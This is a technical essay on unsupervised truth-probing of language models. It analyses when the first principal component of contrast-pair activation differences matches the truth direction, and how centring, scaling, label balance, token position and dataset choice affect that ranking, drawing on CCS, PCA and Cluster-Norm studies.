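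T0 is the clearest evidence that truth is not always the first component. A linear probe can read the answers from T0's activations with 90.5% accuracy, but the first component gets only 65.3%, compared with 79.0% for the bimodality search. Burns and colleagues suggest that T0's results may be unusual because it had already been trained on most of the datasets, including some of the test questions. That training is a good reason to exclude T0 from a comparison with the models' own answers, but a weaker reason to ignore it here, because a model that has learned the tasks well might be expected to represent the answers more prominently.

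T0's result may also differ because its activations were recorded in a different part of the model. For T5 and UnifiedQA, Burns and colleagues recorded activations in the encoder, which received the question and answer together. For T0 they used the decoder, which received only the candidate answer while the question went to the encoder. They chose whichever part generally gave the lower CCS loss. T0 differs from the other two models both in its training and in where its activations were recorded, and we can't separate these two possible causes using the published averages.

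### Agreement between PCA and CCS

CCS and the top component have very similar accuracies. Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate that the top component is 97–98% as effective as CCS. It is based on an earlier version of Burns and colleagues' 2022 paper, which had slightly lower figures for PCA, and the final figures give 98.5%. These ratios make the methods look closer than they are, since random guessing would be 70% as accurate as CCS. Counting only accuracy above 50%, the top component achieves 95% of CCS's gain over chance. The difference in accuracy is 1.1 percentage points, not much more than the standard error of each mean, which Burns and colleagues put at up to 0.8 points.

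Equal accuracy does not show that two methods give the same answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore counted how often CCS and PCA agreed on individual questions, using film reviews (IMDb), reading comprehension (BoolQ) and article topics (DBpedia) with T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5, and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. If two methods have accuracies *p* and *q* and make independent errors, they agree on a fraction

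*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

of the questions. Two methods with 80% accuracy would agree on 68%. The observed agreement was higher than this in every case.

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the consistency condition in CCS has little effect. However, two methods can easily agree more often than they would if they were independent. If the model has the wrong answer to some questions, any two methods that read out its answers will make the same mistakes on those questions, even if they use different directions. The agreement between CCS and PCA therefore fits the view that they find the same feature, but does not prove it.

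Schouten and Bloem provide stronger evidence by removing one term of the CCS loss at a time. They compared directions and also measured accuracy on five datasets where ordinary CCS works well. Average accuracy was 96% with the full loss, 94% with only the confidence term and 65% with only the consistency term.

Schouten and Bloem trained a probe with the consistency term alone, after preventing it from satisfying that term by giving every text a probability of 0.5. To do this, they fixed the length of the probe's direction at one and removed all directions along which the training activations do not vary. The probe still reached only 64%, so the confidence term must do more than rule out that solution. Their explanation is that it pulls the probe towards directions of high variance.

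On those five datasets, the first component of the difference vectors classifies between 87% and 100% of examples correctly, so a method that favors high-variance directions also favors truth. The CCS loss already favors such directions, as PCA does, so the success of CCS is not an independent check on how PCA ranks truth. Schouten and Bloem note that CCS has the same preference when the feature of interest has low variance, which would lead it away from truth.

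### Why average accuracy is not a frequency

The mean of 70.1% covers 50 first components, one for each combination of five models and ten datasets. The mean is not enough to determine how many of the 50 were truth directions. The three invented sets of results below, each for ten datasets, all have the same mean.

| What happens | Mean accuracy | Datasets where truth ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 is truth on five datasets (90% accuracy) and unrelated to truth on the other five (50%) | 70% | 5 |
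| Component 1 is the closest to truth on all ten, but 600 pairs give a poor estimate of the direction (70%) | 70% | 10 |
| Component 1 is another feature that correlates with the correct answer (70%), and truth is component 2 on all ten | 70% | 0 |

The second pattern is realistic. In the previous section's calculation for 600 pairs and 4,096 dimensions, the first component had 68% accuracy, while the direction it estimated had 96% accuracy.

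We can estimate how often the first component tracks truth from the mean accuracy if we assume that every first component either matches the supervised probe or is useless. If the useless ones score 50%, 60% of first components must be truth directions to give a mean of 70.1%. If they score 60%, because the better of two labellings counts and other features correlate with truth, the share is 43%. The estimate depends almost entirely on the score assumed for useless components, so we need results for individual components.

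### Results component by component

An appendix by Schouten and Bloem comes closest to a table of ranks. They classified nine datasets with each of the first five components in turn, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. The table below shows their results for activations from the answer token.

| Dataset | Component 1 | Best of components 2–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 57% (component 5) |
| Spanish–English translations | 98% | 67% (component 5) |
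| Cities and countries | 99% | 63% (component 2) |
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 54% (component 5) |
| IMDb film reviews | 87% | 58% (component 2) |
| EntailmentBank | 82% | 58% (component 4) |
| SNLI | 77% | 77% (component 3) |
| COPA | 54% | 71% (component 2) |
| RTE | 49% | 68% (component 2) |

The first component classifies best on six datasets and ties on SNLI. On most of the six, its accuracy is near 100%, while the other components are near chance. On COPA and RTE (which, like SNLI, tests whether one text follows from another), the first component is close to chance and the second is clearly better.

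CCS also fails on these two exceptions, COPA and RTE. Over 30 random starting points, the best CCS probe reached 68% accuracy on COPA and 61% on RTE, while the median probe reached 55% and 50%. The second component was more accurate than the best CCS probe on both datasets. Using labels to pick the best of several components inflates accuracy somewhat, but so does picking the best of 30 probes.

Burns recalls that in the early PCA experiments, a good direction often appeared in one of the top two components rather than only in the first, which was one reason for trying the bimodality search. The table fits this recollection, since in Schouten and Bloem's answer-token results, one of the first two components is the best of the five, or ties for best, on all nine datasets.

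Component 1 ranks first on six or seven of nine datasets, a much better record than an average accuracy of 70% might suggest. But this result comes from one layer of one model, and several of the datasets are sets of short factual statements. It also depends on the token, since component 1 is best on only four of the nine when the activations come from the full stop after the answer. Because the ranking is based on classification accuracy, a component could also rank first on a dataset by tracking something that merely correlates with the right answer.

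### What random directions reveal about variance

The accuracy of random, untrained probes gives information about truth's share of the variance. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that such probes averaged 75% accuracy in experiments on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90%. In reply to the post, Burns took the high average as further evidence that accurate directions can be prominent.

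The one-signal model from the previous section supports this interpretation. A CCS probe answers "Yes" when *p*⁺ exceeds *p*⁻, which happens exactly when the difference vector has a positive score along the probe's direction. An untrained probe therefore classifies difference vectors by a random direction *w*. In *p* dimensions, the dot product of *w* with the truth direction *t* is about *g*/√*p*, where *g* is a standard normal number. The signal along *w* then has size *a*|*g*|/√*p*. If the total noise variance *N* is spread thinly over many directions, the noise along *w* has a standard deviation of √(*N*/*p*). The number of dimensions cancels out, and the accuracy is Φ(|*g*|*a*/√*N*). Averaged over random directions, this equals

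1/2 + arctan(*a*/√*N*)/π.

The formula turns a random probe's average accuracy into an estimate of the signal's share of the variance, *a*²/(*a*² + *N*).

| Average accuracy of random directions | Signal's share of the variance |
|---|---|
| 52% | 0.4% |
| 55% | 2.4% |
| 60% | 9.5% |
| 65% | 21% |
| 75% | 50% |

An average of 75% would mean that truth accounts for half the variance in the difference vectors. With the noise spread across many directions, truth would rank first.

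The estimate is much lower if the noise is concentrated. In the extreme case where all the noise lies along one competing direction, random directions average 75% accuracy when truth has only about 26% of the variance. The competing direction has the other 74% and ranks first. High accuracy from random directions therefore implies that truth has a large share of the variance, but not necessarily that it ranks first.

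Another result in the 2022 paper suggests that truth has a large share of the variance. Burns and colleagues found that CCS sometimes did well after training on a single contrast pair, although results varied widely between datasets. In the one-signal model, the squared cosine between one difference vector and *t* roughly equals truth's variance share. If truth has half the variance, a difference vector typically lies about 45 degrees from the truth direction, which is very close in thousands of dimensions.

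The 2022 tables contain no random baseline, so part of the top component's 70.1% may come from easy datasets where many directions would have worked.

### Published variance shares

No published table appears to list the rank of truth by cosine, or truth's share of the variance in difference vectors, across several models and datasets. Two papers from 2026 provide related measurements.

Vicidomini studied the differences between activations on paired true and false statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. On facts the model has learned, the first axis separates true from false, and later axes add no separation. Vicidomini computed the axes without centring the differences, but the result is comparable to PCA on balanced pairs, because swapping the two texts in a random half of the pairs would bring the mean difference close to zero without changing the axes. Truth ranks first here,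 but the result comes from one small model and required labelled pairs.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports variance shares for single activations rather than difference vectors. For seven tasks, it compares the variance along a truth probe's direction at layer 25 with the variance along the most variable direction perpendicular to it.

| Task | Truth direction | Most variable perpendicular direction |
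|---|---|---|
| F0 | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| F1 | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| F2 | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| F3 | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| A1 | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| A2 | 0.7% | 36.0% |
| A3 | 0.5% | 28.2% |

These figures are enough to work out the rank in some cases. The first component lies in a plane that contains the truth direction *t* and some perpendicular direction *u*, and has the greatest variance of any direction in that plane. If *t* has more variance than *u*, the first component lies within 45 degrees of *t*, and no other component can be closer. On F1 and F2, *t* has more variance than every perpendicular direction, so truth ranks first.

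On the three A tasks, the first component is nearly perpendicular to truth. The variance along *t* is at least the first component's variance times the squared cosine of the angle between that component and *t*. The first component's variance is at least that of the perpendicular direction in the table. For A1, the squared cosine is therefore at most 1.0/32.6, so the cosine is at most 0.18. The same calculation gives a cosine of at most 0.53 for F3, but it doesn't determine truth's rank for F0.

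Truth's share of the variance ranges from 0.5% to 29.3% within a single layer, depending on the task. Subtracting one member of a contrast pair from the other would remove much of the variance that topic and wording cause in single activations, so truth's share is probably larger in the difference vectors.

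## How centring, scaling and label balance change the rank

### What per-answer centring removes

The argument for a high rank relies on per-answer centring to remove the effect of the answer word. Adding that word to the one-signal model shows when this works. The difference vector of a question becomes

*d* = *u* + *y* *a* *t* + *e*,

where *u* is the effect of ending in "Yes" instead of "No", and *y* *a* *t* and *e* are the truth signal and everything else, as before. Writing μ⁺ and μ⁻ for the mean "Yes" and "No" activations, the centred difference is

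(φ(*x*⁺) − μ⁺) − (φ(*x*⁻) − μ⁻) = *d* − (μ⁺ − μ⁻).

Per-answer centring therefore subtracts the mean difference vector from every difference vector. If the two answers are correct equally often and *e* averages zero, that mean is *u*, so centring leaves *y* *a* *t* + *e*.

Canavan and colleagues expect the answer word to cause most of the difference between the two texts before centring. In the worked example, truth has a variance of 10, a competing feature has 20 and the total is 100. If *u* is perpendicular to both features and has length 20, its squared length is 400, four times the variance of everything else combined. Without centring, the leading direction would be almost exactly *u*. Practically every question would score above zero on it, so the classifier would put them in one group.

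Standard PCA subtracts the mean of its input, so the centring step in the top-component classifier is redundant, provided the software also subtracts the mean before projecting. Centring does matter for CCS, which uses the individual activations, and for decompositions that don't subtract the mean.

The vector *u* also depends on the prompt, because one prompt may end in "Yes" or "No" and another in "positive" or "negative". Burns and colleagues centre each prompt separately. When they train on one dataset and test on another, they also centre each dataset separately. Centring all prompts together would leave each prompt's difference from the average *u* in the activations.

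### Answer words that vary from pair to pair

If the answer words change from question to question, *u* becomes *u*ᵢ, and centring removes only its average *ū*:

*d*ᵢ − *d̄* = (*u*ᵢ − *ū*) + *y*ᵢ *a* *t* + *e*ᵢ.

The DBpedia dataset sorts articles into 14 topics, and each question offers the correct topic and a randomly chosen wrong one, in random order. Suppose the two texts ended in the topic names. Each name would come first about as often as second, so *ū* would be close to zero and centring would remove almost nothing. The differences among 14 word vectors span 13 dimensions. If every two vectors are 20 apart, as "Yes" and "No" were above, the words produce a variance of 400/13, or about 31, in each of those dimensions. Truth, with a variance of 10, would rank 15th, behind those 13 dimensions and the competing feature.

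Burns and colleagues avoid this by listing the two topics in the question as "choice 1" and "choice 2" and ending the texts with those labels. Both texts then contain both topic names, and only the label changes. This isn't possible when the texts end with whole-sentence answers, as in PIQA.

### True-minus-false differences

With pairs of statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", a researcher can subtract the false statement's activation from the true one's. The pairs have no fixed answer word, and *y* is always +1, so the difference vector is *a* *t* + *e*. Its mean, *a* *t*, is the truth signal, so centring removes the signal and leaves only the noise along *t*.

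Vicidomini therefore uses an uncentred decomposition. If the rows of a matrix *D* are the *n* difference vectors, the singular value decomposition finds the eigenvectors of

*D*ᵀ*D* = *d*₁*d*₁ᵀ + *d*₂*d*₂ᵀ + … + *d*ₙ*d*ₙᵀ.

Reversing a pair changes the sign of *d*ᵢ but leaves *d*ᵢ*d*ᵢᵀ unchanged, so the axes of uncentred PCA do not depend on the labels within pairs (Vicidomini's lemma). The lemma does not hold for centred PCA, because its covariance matrix, *D*ᵀ*D*/*n* − *d̄d̄*ᵀ, includes the mean *d̄*, which depends on the order of each pair.

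The table shows the results of both methods on the worked example, with balanced labels. The figures are variances for the centred method and mean squares for the uncentred one.

| Difference vectors | Truth, centred | Truth, uncentred | Answer word, centred | Answer word, uncentred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" minus "No" | 10 | 10 | 0 | 400 |
| Statements, true minus false | 1 | 10 | none | none |
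| Statements, random order | 10 | 10 | none | none |
| "Yes"/"No" pairs, random order | 10 | 10 | 400 | 400 |

Whether to centre the differences depends on how they are taken. Centring true-minus-false differences reduces truth's share of the variance from 10% to about 1%, while failing to centre "Yes"-minus-"No" differences makes the first principal component encode the answer word.

If the statements within each pair are in random order, centring *n* pairs removes on average only 1/*n* of the signal's variance, or about 2% for the 45 pairs of common facts that Vicidomini wrote. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) use a similar arrangement to find directions for concepts such as truthfulness and functions such as honesty. For concepts, they run PCA on differences between unlabelled texts. For functions, they pair a text whose prompt calls for the function with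 one that has a reference prompt, and they reverse the sign of every second difference.

Random or alternating order restores any difference that is the same in every pair, whether or not it concerns truth. With "Yes" and "No" texts, it restores the difference between the answer words (last row of the table). For the functions that Zou and colleagues study, it keeps the difference in wording between the two prompts as well as the function they are meant to elicit.

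Vicidomini's lemma also affects how to read a permutation test. Vicidomini randomly swapped the true and false labels within pairs, repeated the analysis 200 times, and recorded the best AUROC over all layers each time. For the common facts, the best AUROC averaged 0.588 with swapped labels and was 0.938 with the real ones. This gap clearly shows that the axis separates true from false better than chance and the choice of layer would explain. It is not evidence that labels helped to find the axis, because swapping them cannot move it.

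### Scaling

Researchers often rescale activations as well as centring them, and some kinds of scaling can change the rank of truth.

The mildest scaling divides every activation by the same number, which changes neither rank nor variance share. Burns and colleagues do nearly this, dividing the "Yes" activations by a number based on their average length and the "No" activations by a similar number based on theirs. They call this step less essential than centring. If the two numbers differ, content that the texts share no longer cancels exactly. A 2% gap leaves about 0.04% of the shared content's variance in the differences, which is a problem only if that variance is thousands of times larger than truth's.

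Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation can change truth's rank, because the result depends on how each feature is spread over the coordinates. In the worked example, suppose the competing feature lies along a single coordinate, truth is spread evenly over 100 others, and the remaining variance of about 70 is spread over all 4,096. Standardizing the difference vectors gives every coordinate a variance of 1, so the competing feature's variance falls from 20 to 1. Each of the 100 truth coordinates had a variance of only about 0.12, so standardizing raises the variance along *t* from 10 to about 85. Truth moves from component 2 to component 1, although its share falls from 10% to 2% because the total variance is now 4,096. If truth instead lay along the single coordinate and the competing feature were spread over the 100, standardizing would reduce truth's variance to 1, the same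 as thousands of other directions.

A third option is to scale every difference vector to length one. In an uncentred decomposition, a pair's influence is proportional to the squared length of its difference vector. If a tenth of the pairs have vectors three times as long as the rest, those pairs have half the total weight. In four models, Vicidomini compared the raw axis with one computed from unit-length differences.

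| Model | Cosine between the two axes | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.984 | 10° |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.980 | 11° |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.974 | 13° |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.966 | 15° |

The unit-length version classified slightly better in all four, but AUROC rose by at most 0.016, so a few long vectors were not responsible for the axis. These were statement pairs, however. With "Yes" and "No" texts, the order of centring and scaling matters. Dividing each difference by its length before centring makes the length of the constant *u* vary from pair to pair, so subtracting the mean no longer removes it completely.

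Whitening, the most extreme form of scaling, rescales the data along its principal components until every direction has a variance of 1. Any set of perpendicular directions can then serve as the principal components of the whitened difference vectors, so no component ranks first and the rank of truth is undefined.

Whitening the individual activations before taking differences divides the variance of the differences along each direction by the variance of the activations along that direction. PCA on the result is equivalent to the ratio-relative contrast of Schouten and Bloem, and is likewise unstable when there are more dimensions than pairs. Truth still has a rank, but the rank now measures how strongly the two texts in a pair oppose each other.

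### Why unbalanced labels hide truth

Let *p* be the label balance, here the proportion of questions whose correct answer is "Yes". The average of *y* is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so the mean difference vector is *u* + (2*p* − 1)*a* *t*. Unless *p* is one half, centring removes part of the truth signal along with the answer word. Since *y*² is always 1, the variance of *y* is

1 − (2*p* − 1)² = 4*p*(1 − *p*),

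and the variance along *t* falls from *a*² + σ² to 4*p*(1 − *p*)*a*² + σ².

Centring also moves the two groups of questions relative to zero. Their average scores along *t* become 2(1 − *p*)*a* when "Yes" is correct and −2*pa* when "No" is correct. If the noise follows a bell curve, splitting at zero gives an accuracy of

*p* Φ(2(1 − *p*)*a*/σ) + (1 − *p*) Φ(2*pa*/σ).

The table uses the worked example, with *a* = 3 and σ = 1.

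| *p* | 4*p*(1 − *p*) | Variance along *t* | Variance share | Accuracy along *t*, split at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10.0 | 10.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 8.6 | 8.7% | 97.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 6.8 | 7.0% | 90.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 4.2 | 4.5% | 75.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 2.7 | 2.9% | 63.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1% | 50.0% |

Moderate label imbalance reduces the variance of truth only slightly. But at *p* = 0.9, a feature with a variance of 6 would rank above truth. Splitting at zero would also be only 75% accurate, even along the exact truth direction, compared with 90% for always answering "Yes".

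Much of the loss in accuracy comes from the threshold. The two groups are still six standard deviations apart, and moving the threshold from zero into the gap between them restores accuracy to about 99.9%. A histogram of the scores would show this gap without labels. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it does not change along a fixed direction.

Imbalance also makes the direction harder to find. For 600 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, the earlier detection threshold was a signal variance 2.6 times the noise variance. At *p* = 0.9, centring leaves 36% of the signal's variance, so the original variance must be 7.3 times that of the noise. To reach the threshold, a direction must classify 99.6% of balanced questions correctly, compared with about 95% when the training labels are balanced.

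Leaving out the centring would not help. If "Yes" is correct for every question, all the true texts end in "Yes" and all the false ones in "No", so the mean difference combines truth with the answer word, and the two cannot be separated using that vector alone.

Angsten and Hays argue in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* that the method is not purely unsupervised, because guaranteeing balance requires knowing the correct answers. This is true of plain yes-no questions, but when a question offers two options, a researcher can shuffle their order without knowing which is correct. Burns and colleagues do this for both of their topic datasets, which makes "choice 1" correct about half the time.

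### Experiments with unbalanced labels

Angsten and Hays tested CCS on some of the models and datasets from the 2022 paper, discarding questions with one of the two answers to create the imbalance they wanted. On film reviews, accuracy and AUROC both dropped considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, the decline was milder and became considerable at 10/90. Some datasets were surprisingly robust to the imbalance.

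The factor 4*p*(1 − *p*) is 0.64 at 20/80 and 0.36 at 10/90, so it makes sense that small imbalances did little damage. The fall in AUROC is more informative than the fall in accuracy because a misplaced threshold cannot lower AUROC. CCS must therefore have found worse directions.

Canavan and colleagues ran a newer test that included PCA on Llama 3.1 8B, using proposed solutions to school mathematics problems. They varied the proportion of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100% and measured AUROC on a separate test set. When every training solution was correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with balanced data, as the algebra predicts. When every training solution was incorrect, both methods did at least as well as with balanced data.

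The second result is surprising because 4*p*(1 − *p*) is zero in both cases. The formula assumes that the signal has the same size *a* for every question, however. If the size varies independently of *y*, with mean *ā* and variance *v*, the signal's variance is

4*p*(1 − *p*)*ā*² + *v*.

The second term remains however imbalanced the labels are. If a model represents some wrong solutions as obviously wrong and others as plausible, its activations would vary along the truth direction even with no correct solution in the training set. If correct solutions gave more uniform activations, this would explain why only the all-correct set did harm. Canavan and colleagues do not test this explanation.

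The same group tried to separate safe from malicious sequences of computer commands, a task where most real examples would be safe. When the training set was 99% or 100% safe, no method trained on those sequences exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. At 99%, the factor 4*p*(1 − *p*) is 0.04. A probe trained on a separate set of labelled, simple number comparisons reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model.

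Canavan and colleagues suggest a possible remedy but have not tried it: use the model's own answers as rough labels and resample the training set to balance them. Suppose 90% of the correct answers are "Yes" and the rough labels are right 80% of the time for either answer. In a set with equal numbers of questions labelled "Yes" and "No", "Yes" would be correct for 83%. The factor would rise from 0.36 to 0.56, a partial improvement.

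### Centring within clusters

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, by Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, explains how a feature shared by both texts in a pair can still affect the difference between their activations. Suppose half the questions contain one distracting word and half another. The word is the same in both texts of a pair, so it should cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other. But if the model also represents combinations of features, such as "contains the first word and ends in Yes", the effect of the answer word will depend on the distractor, and will be *u*₁ for half the questions and *u*₂ for the rest.

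Ordinary centring subtracts the average of *u*₁ and *u*₂, which leaves an offset of ±(*u*₁ − *u*₂)/2 in the two halves. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ differ by a vector of length 9, this offset has a variance of about 20, the same as the competing feature in the worked example. Centring each half separately would remove the offset, but this requires knowing which questions belong to which half.

Cluster-Norm tries to find the groups automatically.

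1. Average the two activations in each pair.
2. Group the averages with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself. The smallest cluster allowed has five pairs.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean "Yes" activation from the "Yes" activations and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for "No".
4. Train CCS or compute the top component from the results.

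Averaging in step 1 is meant to keep truth from affecting the clustering. If the truth signals of the two texts are equal and opposite, they cancel in the average. For testing, Laurito and colleagues centre the whole test set in the ordinary way, because new questions may not belong to any training cluster.

The main tests ran Mistral-7B on film reviews with distracting words or a fictional character's opinion added, and on CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims, with no distractor.

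| Data | Top component | With Cluster-Norm | CCS | With Cluster-Norm | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words | 51% | 81% | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Reviews with an opinion | 68% | 69% | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| CommonClaim | 66% | 66% | 66% | 65% | 81% |

In the random-word experiment, the change in accuracy came with a change in rank. The first component separated the two distracting words under ordinary centring, but under Cluster-Norm it separated correct "positive" answers from correct "negative" ones. Cluster-Norm also usually helped in five other models, tested at four depths.

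The opinion experiment is less encouraging for PCA, since the top component gained only one point while CCS gained 21. Cluster-Norm made the probes worse in Phi-2, one of the other models. Canavan and colleagues added a professor's opinion to mathematics problems and found no appreciable gain for either CCS or PCA.

The position of the distractor may explain part of this pattern. The random word came at the end of the text, so Laurito and colleagues recorded the activation at that token, and the pair averages probably formed two obvious clusters. An opinion stated earlier in the prompt is only one of many differences between questions. If the clusters follow the topic of the question instead, centring within them does not remove the opinion.

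Cluster-Norm can also remove truth. Centring within a cluster multiplies the truth signal's variance by that cluster's 4*p*(1 − *p*), so the labels need to be balanced inside every cluster as well as overall. Film reviews are a risky case. Averaging the two texts in a pair cancels whether the answer is true, but both texts contain the same review, so the average can still reflect whether the review is positive, which determines the correct answer. If one cluster were 90% positive reviews and the other 90% negative, truth would keep only 36% of its signal variance. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the averages containing no information about the answer, and report that this seems to hold in practice but may need further study.

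Subtracting the mean of a cluster of *m* pairs removes on average 1/*m* of the signal's variance, even when the correct answers are random. The smallest clusters that Cluster-Norm allows have five pairs, so they lose a fifth of the variance on average.

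## How the dataset, prompt and token position change the rank

In the 2022 experiments, Burns and colleagues ended every text with the answer and recorded the activation at the last token. Adding a full stop after the answer and recording the activation at the full stop can move truth from the first component to the second or the fourth.

### From the answer to the full stop

Schouten and Bloem recorded activations at both positions in layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. The table shows accuracies on their nine datasets. The last column is for the leading direction of their difference-relative contrast, which measures how strongly the two texts in a pair oppose each other.

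| Dataset | Component 1, answer | Component 1, full stop | Best of components 1–5, full stop | Contrast direction, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 99% | 51% | 97% (component 2) | 99% |
| Comparisons | 100% | 56% | 94% (component 4) | 93% |
| Amazon reviews | 94% | 53% | 92% (component 2) | 93% |
| Spanish–English translations | 98% | 99% | 99% (component 1) | 99% |
| IMDb film reviews | 87% | 87% | 87% (component 1) | 89% |
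| EntailmentBank | 82% | 86% | 86% (component 1) | 89% |
| SNLI | 77% | 81% | 81% (component 1) | 87% |
| COPA | 54% | 49% | 65% (component 5) | 48% |
| RTE | 49% | 58% | 66% (component 2) | 58% |

On the first three datasets, component 1's accuracy falls from at least 94% to near chance. Averaged over all nine, it drops from 82% to 69%, while the contrast direction's accuracy goes from 83% to 84%. The median CCS probe is also still at least 92% accurate on the three datasets where component 1 fails. Truth is therefore still easy to read at the full stop, but something else varies more than truth does.

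Schouten and Bloem suggest that component 1 is then a direction of high overall variance. Their results support this. Component 1 has at least as much variance in the differences as the contrast direction and no more contrast, so its scores must vary at least as much across the individual texts. This means that some feature that varies greatly from text to text, and that subtraction does not cancel, outranks truth. The paper does not identify this feature.

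The type of question does not explain which datasets fail. Amazon and IMDb both consist of reviews and use "negative" and "positive" as answers, yet only Amazon fails. The sentiment question comes after the review in the Amazon prompt and before it in the IMDb prompt. The reviews also differ, so the prompt may not be the cause.

At both token positions, one of the first four components still exceeds 75% accuracy on the same seven datasets, so a few labels would usually be enough to identify that component.

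### Why some researchers prefer the full stop

Vicidomini reads activations at a final full stop so that both texts in a pair end in the same token. Any difference between the activations there must come from earlier in the text. Without the full stop, "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" end in different words, so the difference vector at the last word includes the difference between "star" and "planet". Centring cannot remove this difference because the words change from pair to pair.

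Vicidomini tested this choice on six models by comparing the first axis of the difference vectors with a logistic regression probe that uses every coordinate of the activation. With the full stop, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.094 higher than the axis's. Without the full stop, the gap shrank to 0.016, and in one model the axis did better than the probe. Vicidomini concludes that the strong one-dimensional signal at the answer comes from the identity of the final word.

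The evidence for that conclusion is weak. At layer 0, before the model has processed the text, the axis reached an average AUROC of 0.534 without the full stop, so the words alone barely separate true statements from false ones. Schouten and Bloem's results suggest another explanation, that truth is more dominant at the answer than at the full stop. In both studies, the leading direction does nearly as well as the best available classifier at the answer, but often does worse than it by a wider margin at the full stop.

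The full stop also changes the truth direction. Vicidomini's axes with and without it have a cosine of 0.474, an angle of about 62 degrees. They are much closer than two random directions would be, but a truth direction estimated at one position is a poor reference for measuring rank at the other.

The two studies disagree about how much the full stop weakens the first component. Vicidomini's first axis still reaches an AUROC of 0.938 on common facts such as capital cities, whereas component 1 in Llama-2-7b scores 51% on cities and countries. Vicidomini chose the layer with the best labelled results, while Schouten and Bloem used layer 16 throughout. The studies also used different models and constructed the pairs differently. Vicidomini's single-author study tested models of at most about three billion parameters, so its results do not show that the first axis would still separate true from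 false statements despite the full stop in a larger model.

### Datasets with more than one contrast

Component 1 does badly on COPA and RTE at both token positions, so those results need a different explanation. Schouten and Bloem looked for one in the eigenvalues of their contrast method, which measure how strongly the pairs are opposed along each direction. If the pairs differ in only one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest.

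Amazon reviews show this pattern at the answer token. COPA has a flatter spectrum in which two eigenvalues stand out, and SNLI's is even more diffuse. The spectrum was generally more diffuse on the datasets where CCS gave unreliable results.

For COPA, Schouten and Bloem examined the questions that scored highest on the leading direction. In one question, the premise is that a host served dinner to his guests, and the task is to choose the likelier effect. The text that chooses "His guests went hungry" scores 3.2, and the one that chooses "His guests were gracious" scores −2.3. Other extreme examples also have unpleasant events at one end and pleasant events at the other. Questions whose two options are similarly pleasant score close to zero.

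Both texts in a COPA pair contain both options, and only the final "choice 1" or "choice 2" differs. That choice determines whether the plausible option is selected, but also whether the pleasant one is. Centring cannot remove the difference in pleasantness because the pleasant option is sometimes first and sometimes second. The same applies to any other property that distinguishes the options, such as length or formality, if the model represents it.

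The second direction classified COPA with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS probes. Schouten and Bloem think this direction probably represents truth. They identified sentiment by reading the most extreme examples and did not measure how well sentiment predicts the scores across the whole dataset.

A researcher can use the spectrum to detect, without any labels, that a dataset contains several contrasts, but not to confirm that a single dominant contrast is truth. If the pleasantness of the options had been the only strong contrast in COPA, its spectrum would have had one dominant component, like Amazon's.

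### Familiar facts and obscure ones

Vicidomini also compared datasets within one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, always using activations at the full stop. The model can reproduce the common facts. CounterFact contains more obscure facts, such as the mother tongues of minor historical figures, and TruthfulQA contains questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

The scores are held-out AUROCs. Vicidomini fitted the axis on four fifths of the pairs and scored the statements in the remaining fifth, repeating this until every pair had been tested. If the scores of true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of *A* corresponds to an accuracy of Φ(Φ⁻¹(*A*)/√2) with the best threshold. The last two columns give these accuracies.

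| Data | Pairs | First axis | Full probe | Gap | Axis accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 | 86% | 95% |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 | 72% | 77% |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 | 60% | 76% |

These figures are not comparable with Schouten and Bloem's accuracies. Their classifier scores the difference between two answers to the same question, which cancels much of the effect of the question's topic. Vicidomini scores single statements, so variation in topic along the axis lowers the AUROC.

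The axis clearly separates familiar facts better than obscure ones, but so does the full probe. Vicidomini argues that truth is spread over more directions when the model doesn't know the facts, because the AUROC gap between the axis and the probe grows from 0.051 to 0.062. This increase is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.022 that Vicidomini gives for one AUROC at 250 pairs, and the gap in accuracy shrinks instead, from about 9 points to 5. The comparison therefore shows that the activations contain less readable information about truth for unfamiliar facts, but not that truth ranks lower.

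Vicidomini repeated the CounterFact test on 14 models. The know-rate is the proportion of 200 CounterFact prompts that a model completes correctly within eight tokens when it always picks the most likely next token.

| Model | Know-rate | First axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 |
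| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 32% | 0.790 | 0.848 | 0.058 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 40% | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.039 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
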